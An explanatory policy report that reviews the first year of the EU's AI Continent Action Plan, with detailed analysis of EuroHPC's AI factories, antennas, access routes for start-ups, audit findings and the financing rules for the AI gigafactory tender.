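# The EU's AI Continent Action Plan after One Year

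## The plan and the Commission's report on its first year

The AI Continent Action Plan is the European Union's programme for becoming a leading power in artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted it on 9 April 2025. The plan covers computing power, data, skills, the use of AI by companies and public bodies, and the rules they have to follow.

On 9 April 2026, exactly a year after publishing the plan, the Commission reported on its progress. It said the EU had 19 AI factories and 13 AI factory antennas. An AI factory is a publicly funded centre, built around a supercomputer, that gives companies and researchers computing time, data and advice. An antenna is a national support office through which local users reach the computing power of an AI factory in another country. The Commission also counted 76 expressions of interest in AI gigafactories, covering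 60 sites in 16 member states. Gigafactories are planned computing sites for training and running advanced AI models, much larger than AI factories and mostly privately financed. The Commission said it had also earmarked €1 billion in funding calls to get more organisations using AI.

The Commission's main statement on the first year, available as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*, runs to fewer than 300 words and doesn't include the gigafactory figures. Those come from a list of milestones that the European Commission posted on Futurium, its online discussion platform, and from press coverage such as The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* (2026). Two longer publications came out on the same day, according to the European Commission's *New EU reports mark one year of the AI Continent Action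 Plan* (2026). One is about how public administrations can adopt AI, and the other, from the Commission's in-house science service, is about the role of scientific evidence in EU policy on AI. Neither focuses on the plan's deadlines, so readers who want to compare its promises with the results need the original text from April 2025.

### What the Commission can do with money

The Commission manages EU spending programmes but does not decide how much money they get. All EU spending must fit within a seven-year budget called the multiannual financial framework. The current framework runs from 2021 to 2027 and totals €1,216 billion, according to the Council of the EU's *The EU's long-term budget*. It caps spending for each year and each broad policy area. The Commission proposes the framework, the member states' governments must agree on it unanimously in the Council, and the European Parliament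 can then approve or reject it but in practice cannot amend it.

The money comes from national contributions, import duties, fines on companies that break competition law, and a charge on countries for plastic packaging they don't recycle. According to the European Parliament's *The EU’s long-term budget explained*, the largest share goes to farming, fisheries and the environment, followed by support for poorer regions.

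Two programmes in this budget matter most for AI. Horizon Europe, which funds research and innovation, has €93.5 billion for the seven years, according to EUbusiness' *EUR 14 billion for Horizon Europe to boost EU research and innovation* (2025). The Digital Europe Programme, which funds the rollout of digital technology, has just over €8.1 billion, according to the European Commission. Together they make up about 8% of the seven-year budget, and AI is only one of many things they fund.

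The Commission has real discretion over how to spend the money within such a programme. It draws up work programmes, which set out the topics it will fund and how much is available. It then opens calls for proposals, and universities, companies and public bodies compete for grants. By adding more AI topics to a work programme, the Commission can direct money to AI without reopening the seven-year budget, but it cannot increase the programme's total budget this way.

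Time is also a constraint. In December 2025 the Commission adopted the main Horizon Europe work programme for 2026 and 2027, worth €14 billion. It is the last of the current period, according to the European Commission's *Adoption of Horizon Europe Work Programme for 2026–2027*. The EU must also agree a budget each year within the seven-year limits. For 2027 the Commission proposed €200 billion in total, including €12.8 billion for Horizon Europe, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission proposes €12,8 billion for Horizon Europe in 2027* (2026).

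Spending after 2027 depends on the EU's next long-term budget, for which the Commission proposed almost €2 trillion in 2025. On 11 June 2026 the Cyprus presidency of the Council put forward a revised negotiating text that included figures. EU leaders had asked for a deal before the end of the year.

Even after money has been allocated to a programme, it takes time to reach recipients. EU budget rules separate commitments, which the European Commission defines as legally binding promises to spend, from payments, the amounts paid out. A commitment made in one year can lead to payments over several later years. The same euro can therefore appear first in an announcement, then in a call for proposals, then in a signed grant and finally in a payment, so it helps to check which stage a funding figure describes.

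The EU and national governments, by contrast, buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a separate legal body created in 2018 and based in Luxembourg. Its members are the EU, more than 30 European countries and three private associations. The countries, known as participating states, include some outside the EU, such as Norway and Türkiye.

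EuroHPC has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021–2027. The EU puts in about €3.08 billion, the participating states match that sum, and the private members add about €900 million, according to the European Commission's *European High Performance Computing* (2022). The EU's share is not a separate pot. As the European Commission's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* page shows, it consists of €1.9 billion from the Digital Europe Programme, €900 million from Horizon Europe and €200 million from the Connecting Europe Facility, a programme for infrastructure links. (These round figures add up to slightly less than €3.08 billion.)

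EuroHPC's Governing Board, where the Commission sits alongside the national governments, makes funding decisions. The Commission therefore cannot create an AI factory on its own; a participating state has to want one and help pay for it. The Commission also cannot expand EuroHPC's role alone. It had to propose a change to the body's founding regulation in January 2024 to bring in AI factories, and the Council later adopted another to let the EU invest in gigafactories.

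### The plan of April 2025

The action plan is a communication, a type of policy paper in which the Commission tells the other EU institutions what it intends to do. It is not a law and has no budget of its own. The Commission could take some of the plan's actions itself, such as opening a help desk. Others needed EuroHPC, national governments, private investors or new legislation.

The plan also marked a change of emphasis. The Joint Research Centre's *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?* (2026) traces EU policy on AI from early strategy papers in 2018, through a white paper in 2020, to the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk and entered into force in August 2024. Most of that work was about principles and rules. In *Making Europe an AI continent*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2025) saw a growing concern with competitiveness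 in the plan. The obstacles she listed were a fragmented single market, limited private investment, and dependence on foreign cloud services and chips.

The European Commission made a similar diagnosis in its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025). It counted more than 6,800 AI startups in the EU but acknowledged that only 13.5% of companies had adopted AI as of 2024, and that the EU trailed the United States and China in data-centre capacity. It organised its response into five pillars.

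Computing is the longest of them and has most of the numbers. By April 2025 EuroHPC had selected 13 AI factories in two rounds, with a third round still open. The Commission wrote that all selected factories and antennas would be "fully operational" by the end of 2025. It also planned to buy and install nine new AI supercomputers during 2025 and 2026 and upgrade an existing one, which would more than triple EuroHPC's computing capacity for AI. Some of the new machines could therefore arrive after the factories were supposed to be fully operational. The Commission may have assumed that a centre could offer advice and time on an older machine while it waited for the new one.

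The plan itself gives only the end-of-2025 date for this target, but the European Commission also published looser versions. Its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) factsheet has "13 AI factories by 2026", and its *AI Continent Action Plan* web page has "at least 13 operational AI factories by 2026". The Commission put total funding for supercomputers and AI factories at €10 billion over 2021–2027, a period that was already more than half over.

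The Commission also wanted up to five larger facilities, called gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors. The best-equipped AI factories had up to 25,000. The Commission believed a gigafactory could train models with hundreds of trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The financing was to come through InvestAI, which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had launched in Paris in February 2025 to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories.

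When EU documents describe money as "mobilised", the total includes money that the Commission expects others to invest. Under the plan, the EU and member states would give grants, private partners would finance the rest, and guarantees could make the investment less risky for those partners. The Commission asked for expressions of interest on the day it published the plan and scheduled the official call for the last quarter of 2025. The EU did not launch the tender until July 2026, and by then it was for up to seven sites, according to Open Future's *AI Continent Action Plan*, a critical timeline of the policy, and ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

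The third computing target concerned ordinary data centres, which companies build and run. The Commission aimed to at least triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years, so between 2030 and 2032, and to meet the needs of businesses and public administrations by 2035. It gave no figure for existing capacity, which makes the tripling hard to check. To reach the target, it planned a new law, the Cloud and AI Development Act. The Commission said that getting a permit for a data centre in Europe often took more than 48 months, and the law would simplify permits for projects that use energy and water efficiently. The Commission meant to propose the law by the first quarter of 2026 but did not do so until 3 June 2026. The Parliament and the Council must still agree on the proposal before it becomes law.

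On data, the plan mainly promised another document, a Data Union Strategy on how to make more data available and simplify the rules for sharing it, due in the third quarter of 2025. More practically, it promised Data Labs, attached to the AI factories, that would collect data from different sources, clean it and give AI developers access under agreed conditions. The Commission scheduled the labs for the second half of 2025 but set no target for how much data they should hold or how many developers should use them.

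The skills pillar centred on an AI Skills Academy, which the Commission wanted to launch in the second quarter of 2025. The Academy would run a pilot degree in generative AI, an apprenticeship programme, fellowships for researchers and young professionals, and schemes to help women return to the field after a career break. The Commission also planned to open the first "Legal Gateway Offices" in partner countries by 2026 to make it easier for skilled workers, including those in information technology, to come to the EU. This part of the plan also includes no target for how many people to train or recruit.

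The Commission scheduled the Apply AI Strategy, its programme for getting industry and public bodies to use AI, for the third quarter of 2025. The European Digital Innovation Hubs, a network of advice centres, would focus on AI from December 2025. Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme would issue calls for close to €700 million in generative AI funding by the first quarter of 2026. The Commission took the 13.5% of companies already using AI as its starting point, but set no target or deadline in the plan for raising that share.

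The pillar on rules was the most modest. The Commission promised an AI Act Service Desk by July 2025, where companies, especially small ones, could get free answers about what the law requires of them. The Commission would also ask businesses where the Act was causing trouble, to make compliance easier and consider "possible simplification". It argued that the EU should gain experience with the new rules before considering any further legislation on AI.

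### From targets to claims

A year later, the Commission reported under the same five headings, renaming the last one "trustworthy AI". It made four kinds of claims: that something is running, has been selected, has been proposed, or has money set aside for it.

| Pillar | Target in April 2025 | Claim in April 2026 | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | All selected AI factories and antennas fully operational by end of 2025; official call for up to five gigafactories in Q4 2025; at least triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years | 19 AI factories "deployed" and 13 antennas; 76 expressions of interest in gigafactories | Factories and antennas: selected, in wording that suggests they are running. Gigafactories: proposed |
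| Data | Data Union Strategy in Q3 2025; Data Labs in Q3–Q4 2025 | Data Union Strategy launched | Proposed |
| Skills | AI Skills Academy in Q2 2025; first Legal Gateway Offices by 2026 | EU-India gateway office launched in February 2026; work under way on the Academy | Office: running. Academy: proposed |
| Adoption | Apply AI Strategy in Q3 2025; close to €700 million in generative AI calls by Q1 2026 | €1 billion in funding calls earmarked; a network of AI-powered medical screening centres; a "frontier AI grand challenge" | Mainly money set aside |
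| Rules | AI Act Service Desk in July 2025; a process to find out where companies struggle with the Act | Service Desk launched; "AI Omnibus" to simplify the rules | Desk: running. Omnibus: proposed |

The computing row is the hardest to classify. "Deployed" sounds like machines and staff at work. But 19 is also the number of AI factories that EuroHPC had selected by then: seven in the first round, six in March 2025 and six more that October, when the European Office of Cyprus' *EU announces AI Factories Antennas across Member States and partner countries* put the total at 19 across 16 member states. The figure is therefore a count of selections, and it would be the same whether every site was busy or some were still waiting for their computers. (The 16 member states with AI factories are a separate count from the 16 in the gigafactory responses.)

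A response to the 2025 call for expressions of interest in gigafactories commits the Commission to even less. The call asked groups to describe their partners, budget, location and technical plans so that discussions could begin. One group's proposal can cover more than one site or overlap with another's.

The Commission had already announced the €1 billion for adoption in October 2025, together with the Apply AI Strategy, so the money was not new in April 2026 (Cyprus Mail, *EU rolls out $1.1 billion plan to ramp up AI*, 2025). Critics have since objected that it came from programmes already approved. In its main statement the Commission called the money "already earmarked", while The Brussels Times reported dozens of calls worth "up to" €1 billion. In both descriptions, the figure is the amount for which organisations can apply, not the amount the Commission has awarded or paid out.

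The Commission left some of the 2025 targets out of its anniversary statement. It did not mention the tripling of data-centre capacity or the Cloud and AI Development Act, which it had yet to propose. It also gave no news of the Data Labs and no updated figure for the share of companies that use AI.

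## The 19 AI factories and their 13 antennas

The Commission's figure of 19 is the number of AI factories selected, and selection is an early step. Each site then needs an agreement with the host, a tender, a purchase contract, delivery and testing before it has its first users. At the Finnish site, getting from selection to first users will take at least two and a half years.

### From a call to a working machine

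In September 2024 the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (JU) opened two calls for expressions of interest. It was looking for "hosting entities" (EuroHPC JU, 2025), which house and operate AI-optimised supercomputers. These machines rely heavily on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculating in AI.

The bidder is usually a national supercomputing centre or a university, working with partners. In Lithuania, Vilnius University teamed up with three other universities, the State Data Agency and the national radio and television centre, which is providing the building. Romania's partners include the national council of small and medium-sized companies, according to EuroHPC JU's (2025) announcement of the last round's winners. Countries can also join each other's bids. Portugal, Romania and Türkiye are partners in the Barcelona factory, according to European Interest's *European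 institution selects seven consortia to establish AI factories in the EU*, and five countries joined Finland's.

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026), a set of slides from January, lists 15 sites that bid for a new AI machine and one, Barcelona, that is upgrading its existing supercomputer. The other three, in France, Greece and the German town of Jülich, each attached their AI factory to a large supercomputer that EuroHPC was already planning or building.

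EuroHPC's Governing Board chooses among the bids after each cut-off date. EuroHPC then signs an agreement with each host and looks for a supplier. By March 2025 it had signed the first of these agreements, according to Techzine's *Six new European locations for AI factories*.

The EU pays its share of the hardware through the Digital Europe Programme and its share of the services, such as training and expert advice, through Horizon Europe, according to EUbusiness. The host country and its partners pay the rest.

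The contract for LUMI-AI, the new machine for the Finnish factory, for example, is worth €387.8 million, including installation and maintenance. EuroHPC pays half, and the six countries in the consortium share the other half, according to LUMI. Norway is contributing €20.4 million. For that it gets more computing power than its own most powerful supercomputer has, as Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) points out. Czechia is paying €7.37 million, according to IT4Innovations' *Czech Republic Gains Access to One of Europe’s Most Powerful Supercomputers* (2026).

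The EU sometimes pays less than half. According to EuroHPC JU, the EU contribution to its earlier mid-range machines and upgrades is €53.6 million out of €153.1 million, or 35%. EuroHPC JU also covers 35% of those machines' running costs, and 50% for the largest machines. A country that wants an AI factory therefore pays part of the purchase price and part of the electricity and staff costs for years afterwards.

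### Three rounds and €2.6 billion

EuroHPC has picked AI factories three times. The list on its own website matches the Commission's total.

| Selected | Countries | Investment, EU and national |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Spain, Sweden | €1.5 billion |
| March 2025 | Austria, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Poland, Slovenia | About €485 million |
| October 2025 | Czechia, Lithuania, Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain | Over €500 million |

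Germany, Poland and Spain each have two factories, so the 19 sites are in 16 countries. The amounts come from European Interest for the first round, ActuIA's *EuroHPC selects six new sites* for the second and EU Reporter for the third.

EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists €2.6 billion alongside the 19 factories and 13 antennas. The funding adds up to that figure only if the antennas are included. The three rounds come to roughly €2.49 billion, and the antennas add about €110 million, half of it from the EU.

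The €2.6 billion is public money, about half from the EU and the rest from national governments. The Commission's €10 billion figure in the action plan is much higher because it also covers EuroHPC's other supercomputers and goes back to 2021.

### Are the factories "deployed"?

On 9 April 2026, the Commission described the 19 factories as "deployed". EuroHPC, which is responsible for building them, was more cautious before and after that date. In March, EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) described the factories and antennas as becoming "gradually operational" during 2026. In late April, EuroHPC JU (2026) said it was "overseeing the implementation" of the 19. An official progress report that the Council of the EU circulated in June still described them as "gradually becoming operational".

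The looser target on the European Commission's web page, at least 13 operational AI factories by 2026, matched EuroHPC's timetable. In March 2025 EuroHPC said it would deploy the six second-round sites in 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EuroHPC JU selects 6 additional AI Factories* (2025).

The table below shows the factories' hardware, which is a firmer test than the wording. It starts from EuroHPC's January 2026 list and adds the contracts and openings EuroHPC has announced since. "None listed" means that EuroHPC did not name an existing machine for the factory to offer while it waits.

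| AI factory | Machine in use | AI machine planned, with latest documented stage |
|---|---|---|
| JAIF (Jülich, Germany) | JUPITER | The same machine, running |
| Pharos (Greece) | Daedalus | The same machine, inaugurated October 2026 |
| AI2F (France) | None listed | Alice Recoque, due in 2027 |
| BSC AIF (Barcelona, Spain) | MareNostrum 5 | Upgrade, in procurement in January 2026 |
| IT4LIA (Bologna, Italy) | Leonardo | New machine, ordered April 2026 |
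| LUMI AIF (Kajaani, Finland) | LUMI | LUMI-AI, ordered August 2026, due in second half of 2027 |
| L-AIF (Luxembourg) | MeluXina | MeluXina-AI, ordered July 2026 |
| BRAIN++ (Bulgaria) | Discoverer | New machine, in preparation in January 2026 |
| SLAIF (Slovenia) | Vega | Vega-AI, in preparation in January 2026 |
| HammerHAI (Stuttgart, Germany) | None listed | HammerHAI, ordered March 2026 |
| MIMER (Linköping, Sweden) | None listed | New machine, ordered April 2026, installation planned for later that year |
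| PIAST (Poznań, Poland); AI:AT (Vienna, Austria) | None listed | New machines, in preparation in January 2026 |
| Gaia (Kraków, Poland); RO AI (Bucharest, Romania); NLAIF (Amsterdam, Netherlands); CZAI (Ostrava, Czechia); 1HealthAI (Galicia, Spain); LitAI (Vilnius, Lithuania) | None listed | New machines, planned as of January 2026 |

Based on this evidence, two of the 19 factories have the supercomputer they were planned around. Six are using an older one until their new or upgraded one arrives, and 11 have none listed. At least one more site has probably signed a contract than the table shows, because EuroHPC called LUMI-AI its sixth order for an AI factory supercomputer and the table includes only five.

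The orders also came late. w.media's *HammerHAI Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) describes HammerHAI, in Stuttgart, as the first standalone supercomputer under the scheme. EuroHPC signed the order for it on 16 March 2026, 15 months after choosing the site and less than four weeks before the Commission's anniversary statement. The Swedish order followed on 21 April and the Italian one a day later (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Luxembourg's came in July (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

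All these belong to the first round, for which EuroHPC had promised five new supercomputers by the end of 2026, as reported in Data Center Dynamics' *EuroHPC JU names seven AI factory hosting sites*. When the Commission called the factories deployed, EuroHPC had ordered just one of the five. LUMI-AI will miss the date by at least six months. In Sweden, NAISS's *Bull to deliver AI-optimised supercomputer for Mimer AI Factory* (2026) still had installation planned for later in 2026. (NAISS, the national supercomputing organisation, also runs Arrhenius, a separate EuroHPC machine that opened in September.)

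An AI factory can offer some services before it has a new computer. EuroHPC's design for a factory includes training, programming help, data storage and a single point of contact for companies, and a centre can begin much of that with staff alone. It can also help users apply for time on a machine elsewhere. But it cannot yet add computing power, which is the heading under which the Commission reported the 19 factories.

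Counting factories also hides how much they differ in size. *Bull announces AI infrastructure contract for Mimer AI Factory in Sweden* (Milburn, 2026) reports that the Swedish contract is worth €30 million over five years. LUMI-AI costs nearly 13 times as much.

Processor numbers would be a better measure, but EuroHPC's figures for individual factories are incomplete. MeluXina-AI, in Luxembourg, will have just over 2,100 processors, according to EuroHPC JU, compared with around 25,000 at the largest sites. Across the whole network, EuroHPC counted 30,324 GPUs in January 2026, in eight supercomputers of varying age. Another 27,104, all newer Nvidia GH200s, were about to come into service in JUPITER, Daedalus and Arrhenius.

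### JUPITER in Jülich

Most of those 27,104 processors must be in JUPITER, in Jülich in western Germany. It is Europe's first exascale supercomputer, meaning it can do at least a billion billion calculations per second. In *JUPITER*, heise online expected the machine to offer by far the largest computing resources for AI and science in Europe.

JUPITER opened in September 2025. In October it was fourth in the TOP500, a world ranking of supercomputers, and it was still in the top ten in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The European Commission has called it the greenest supercomputer in the world, citing an assessment made while engineers were still installing it.

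Users may have to wait for access to a supercomputer after it is inaugurated. In January 2026, four months after JUPITER's launch, EuroHPC listed it as "soon in production". By March it seems to have reached acceptance, the stage at which a buyer checks that a machine performs as the contract requires. Daedalus was inaugurated only in October 2026, when EuroHPC JU (2026) placed it among the world's 50 most powerful supercomputers, and it may face a similar delay.

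EuroHPC selected the JUPITER AI Factory (JAIF) in March 2025 to bring companies and researchers to the JUPITER supercomputer and help them use it. JAIF works with two existing German AI service centres, WestAI and hessian.AISC, and with the German AI Association. It will also have an experimental platform for developing and testing new kinds of AI models. heise online reported plans for an additional computer module for the factory.

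AI developers share JUPITER with other users. EuroHPC also gives time on its supercomputers to traditional scientific computing, such as large simulations, through separate application routes. The purchase budget for EuroHPC's exascale programme is €567.8 million, and the EU provides exactly half.

JUPITER is the strongest evidence that the AI factories have real computing power behind them, but engineers were already installing it when the Commission published the action plan in April 2025. EuroHPC had also described Daedalus as an upcoming machine when it selected the Greek factory in December 2024. The two planned machines that have opened so far are therefore the two that depended least on the plan. The AI factory scheme added staff, services and access for companies at these sites.

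### How a start-up gets computing time

Suppose a small Portuguese software company wants to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on the company's own data. It has no suitable computer and would rather not rent one from a cloud provider.

The eligibility rules are easy to meet. The EuroHPC JU website lists more than 40 eligible countries, including every EU member state, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Israel, Tunisia and Ukraine. This list applies to time on the older machines, and the rules for newer ones can differ. The company does not have to use a factory in its own country. It applies online through a central EuroHPC portal and picks a supercomputer.

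It then has to choose a route. Three are for industry, and they differ mainly in how much computing the applicant needs.

| Route | Size of allocation | Longest duration | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small | 3 months | Within 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU hours | 3 months | Within 4 working days |
| Large Scale | More than 50,000 GPU hours | 1 year | After an evaluation, with two cut-off dates a month |

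Playground access to the AI factories is for beginners. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) describes a brief application and checks that the company is eligible and that the project will run on the chosen machine. EuroHPC takes projects in the order they arrive, without a competition between them, and the factory that runs the machine helps the newcomer get started.

Fast Lane works in the same order but assumes some experience with supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. Only the Large Scale route involves a competitive evaluation; its one-year limit comes from EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*. The waiting times are those EuroHPC advertises, and they do not include how long a busy machine takes to run the job afterwards.

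The largest Fast Lane allocation, 50,000 GPU hours, is enough to run about 23 GPUs day and night for three months. That is plenty for fine-tuning a modest model, but a factory with 25,000 processors could provide the same amount in two hours. Developers who want to train a big model from scratch need the Large Scale route, and even then the hardware limits them. The Council of the EU considers the largest AI factories suited mainly to middle-range models, which is part of its case for gigafactories.

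Companies pay nothing, but they have to acknowledge EuroHPC in any publications about the work, contribute to events and hand in a report at the end.

Free access is limited, with the industrial routes together allowed up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of machine time, according to the ADR Association (2025), an industry body for AI, data and robotics. That share is only part of the total, because the host countries keep some of the time they have paid for. Some winners of awards from the European Innovation Council, the EU's fund for start-ups, get priority without further evaluation.

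Researchers and public bodies have a separate route for AI projects. It gives them a fixed allocation for 12 months after about a month of peer review. This is still quick for EuroHPC, whose traditional route for its largest scientific projects takes six months.

The scheme offers start-ups a fast, free way to train or test AI systems, but it is less suited to running a finished product. Playground and Fast Lane allocations last at most three months, and a company with paying customers needs reliable computing for longer than that.

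### Use so far, and what the auditors found

By January 2026 EuroHPC JU had awarded about 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects since its first machine opened to users in December 2021, an average of around 62,000 node hours per project. A node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer, and in these machines a GPU node typically holds about four GPUs.

The eight supercomputers that were running in January 2026 have 23,466 nodes in total. Running continuously, these nodes would provide about 206 million node hours a year. Over four years, EuroHPC has allocated the equivalent of about eight or nine months of that capacity. This is not a rate of use, because several machines started later than others and the host countries allocate their own share separately.

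We can also learn little about the AI factories from these totals. They cover climate models and molecular simulations as well as AI, and they begin three years before EuroHPC selected the first factory. They also count hours awarded, which projects may not fully use. The number of start-ups served at each site and the share of GPU time they used would better show whether the factories are reaching the small companies they are meant for.

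The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's accounts, examined the start of the scheme in its report on 2024. It found EuroHPC's accounts reliable and its income and payments legal and regular, but raised concerns about speed and priorities.

EuroHPC awarded the first seven factories €653 million from the Digital Europe Programme and €112 million from Horizon Europe. To fund them, it cancelled other planned investments or postponed them to 2025–2027. The budget available for new commitments fell by 73% in a year, to €307 million, while EuroHPC prepared the AI projects. The auditors accepted the reason for the switch, which was that EuroHPC and its member countries considered AI strategically important. But the switch meant that EuroHPC committed only 22% of its 2024 budget for Digital Europe investments, compared with 89% the year before.

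National contributions were also slow to arrive. By the end of 2024, the participating states had contributed €140 million of the €2.99 billion they are due to provide under the current seven-year budget, or 5%, compared with 29% for the EU. This figure understates the states' spending because it excludes cash they pay directly to contractors. Private members had contributed €2.8 million out of €900 million. The auditors attributed this to rules that bar private members from taking part in buying supercomputers or setting up AI factories, which together make up some 70% of EuroHPC's activities.

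EuroHPC was also short of staff. It needed 54 people to manage around €7 billion. The Commission had added 39 posts for this purpose, but 14 were still empty at the end of 2024, a year after all of them should have been filled. The auditors warned that this could prevent EuroHPC from carrying out its plans. They also flagged advances that EuroHPC had paid to a supplier whose finances were in doubt. EuroHPC estimated that up to €88.4 million could be at risk.

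The audit covers only the first of the three selection rounds, so it cannot explain every later delay. But it describes an organisation that had vacancies and a backlog just before taking on 12 more factories and 13 antennas.

### What an antenna has, and what it lacks

Hosting an antenna is a cheaper way for a country to take part than hosting an AI factory. EuroHPC JU describes the idea as building a network across the EU "without having to invest in a dedicated supercomputer every time". Specialists at the antenna's national office find local companies and researchers that could use AI, help them with their algorithms and connect them to a partner factory.

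Seven EU member states have an antenna: Belgium, Cyprus, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta and Slovakia. The other six are in Iceland, Moldova, North Macedonia, Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. EuroHPC opened the call for antennas on the day the Commission published the action plan, and it announced the results in October 2025.

An antenna can be linked to more than one factory. Belgium's is linked to those around LUMI in Finland and JUPITER in Germany, according to TravelMole's *Europe expands AI Factory network with 6 new sites and 13 antennas*. The Belgian antenna plans to support start-ups and smaller companies in fields that include health, defence, robotics and space.

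The EU is putting around €55 million into the 13 antennas and the countries involved are matching it, according to AIwire's *EuroHPC JU Selects AI Factory Antennas to Broaden AI Factories Initiative* (2025). Together, that averages about €8.5 million per antenna. This can pay for a fair number of advisers, but not for even a mid-range supercomputer, which costs €30–50 million by the Council's estimate.

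The antennas' weakness is that they depend on their partner factories. An antenna adds no large machine to the network, so its users join the same queues as everyone else, and if the partner factory is still waiting for its new supercomputer, they have to wait too. For example, Cyprus's antenna, Pharos-CY, is named after its Greek partner factory, whose own machine opened only in October 2026.

EuroHPC is also preparing mid-range supercomputers in two of the countries with antennas: CASPIr in Ireland and LEVENTE in Hungary. Neither counts as one of the 19 AI factories.

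Of the 27 member states, 23 have an AI factory or an antenna, which is an office linked to a factory. Denmark and Estonia take part in the Finnish factory, and Portugal in the one in Barcelona. Only Croatia has no such link, but its companies can still apply directly to EuroHPC for computing time.

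## How the AI gigafactories are to be financed

The EU and national governments buy the supercomputers for the AI factories, but private consortia are supposed to raise the money for the gigafactories, build them and run them. Public bodies will then pay for a share of the computing power as customers. The headline figure for the programme is €30 billion, of which the EU has so far set aside €1 billion.

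### The two routes in Regulation 2026/150

In July 2025 the Commission proposed letting EuroHPC support gigafactories (Council of the European Union, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC*, 2025), and the Council adopted the final text on 16 January 2026. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) allows the EU to support a gigafactory in two ways.

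The EU can help finance an AI gigafactory in two ways. First, it can contribute to construction by paying up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and EuroHPC then owns the corresponding share of the machines for at least five years. Second, it can commit in advance to buying compute time, the right to use the site's processors, worth up to 17% of the same cost.

One or more participating states must at least match the EU's funding, whichever route the EU takes. The consortium pays for everything else, including electricity and staff. The EU and the states receive compute time in proportion to their contributions.

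The 17% applies to much less than the full cost of a site. The definition in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) includes chips, storage, networks, racks, the cooling for the machines and the software to run them, but excludes the building, site preparation, general utilities and running costs.

The Council also raised the limit on the EU's contribution to EuroHPC for 2021–2027 by about €1 billion, to €4.12 billion, which includes €160 million for quantum research. Governments can pay their share of a gigafactory with money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund or regional funds, so some of the "national" money may come from the EU too. They had until 31 August 2026 to transfer any recovery money to EuroHPC.

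### What a purchase contract changes

In draft slides from 2025, EuroHPC JU proposed public grants of up to 35% of the cost of computing equipment and listed buying compute time among the other options. Later, in answers about the coming call, it said bidders would choose between grants and compute purchases. The tender it opened on 30 July 2026 offers only a contract to buy compute time.

The main difference for the company running the site is when the public money arrives. A construction grant would arrive at the start, so the company would have less to borrow. With a purchase contract, it has to finance the whole site first. EuroHPC starts paying only when the site has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate, which can be up to 18 months after the two sides sign, and it spreads the payments over five years. If they sign in mid-2027, the first payment might not arrive until the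 end of 2028.

The contract can still help the company borrow, because it guarantees part of the company's future income. EuroHPC calls the public buyers a "strategic anchor customer", meaning a large buyer whose advance commitment makes a project easier to finance. But the company carries the risk of delays and cost overruns during construction.

The purchase contract is safer for taxpayers at the beginning, because the public will not have paid for a half-built data centre if a consortium runs out of money before opening. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a preliminary presentation from June, operators could claim payment each quarter only for services they had already delivered.

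In return, the public gives up ownership of the machines. If EuroHPC had paid for part of them, it would have owned that part. A consortium that later took over EuroHPC's share would have owed the EU compute time equal to the share's remaining value. When a purchase contract ends, the public buyers have no equipment to use or sell.

They could also end up paying too much. Bidders must quote prices for the whole life of the contract, and the price of AI computing can change a great deal in five years. EuroHPC's formula for updating prices in later contracts accounts for inflation and cloud prices, but it applies to only 80% of the price. If cloud prices halved and there were no inflation, the contract price would fall by 40%. The first contract appears to have no such adjustment.

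The public buyers also cannot be sure that enough people will want the compute time they have bought. Under the regulation, the EU's share is free for public bodies, for smaller companies' innovation work and for industrial research with EU funding. Under the model EuroHPC presented in June, the public buyers could also resell compute time, which could limit the loss if demand is too low.

The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood thinks the scheme looks more like a public subsidy for private enterprise than a traditional EU-funded public resource. Whether he is right depends largely on the price public buyers pay. Anything they pay above the market rate is a subsidy, while at or below that rate the operator's direct benefit is a guaranteed sale.

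EuroHPC asks for prices that reflect the discounts normal for large, long-term orders. But price counts for only a quarter of a bid's final score. Another quarter is for the number of chips and the range of services, and half is for the quality of the project, including its finances. A bidder that charges twice as much as the cheapest one loses 12.5 points out of 100, which it could recover on the other criteria.

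### Seven sites in two sizes

EuroHPC wants to select up to seven consortia, four for medium-sized gigafactories (lot 1 of the tender) and three for large ones (lot 2). Each site would open with fewer chips and add more later. EuroHPC measures the chips in "H100-equivalents", a unit based on the performance of Nvidia's H100, a processor launched in 2022.

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
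| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips in phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum chips in phase 2 | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| EU purchase in phase 1 | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU purchase in phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| EU maximum per site | €500 million | €1 billion |
| Maximum with equal national money | €1 billion | €2 billion |
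| Power for computing in phase 2 | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |

The 17% cap also applies, and whichever limit is lower counts. A consortium can install as many chips as it likes, but it gets no extra EU money for exceeding these limits.

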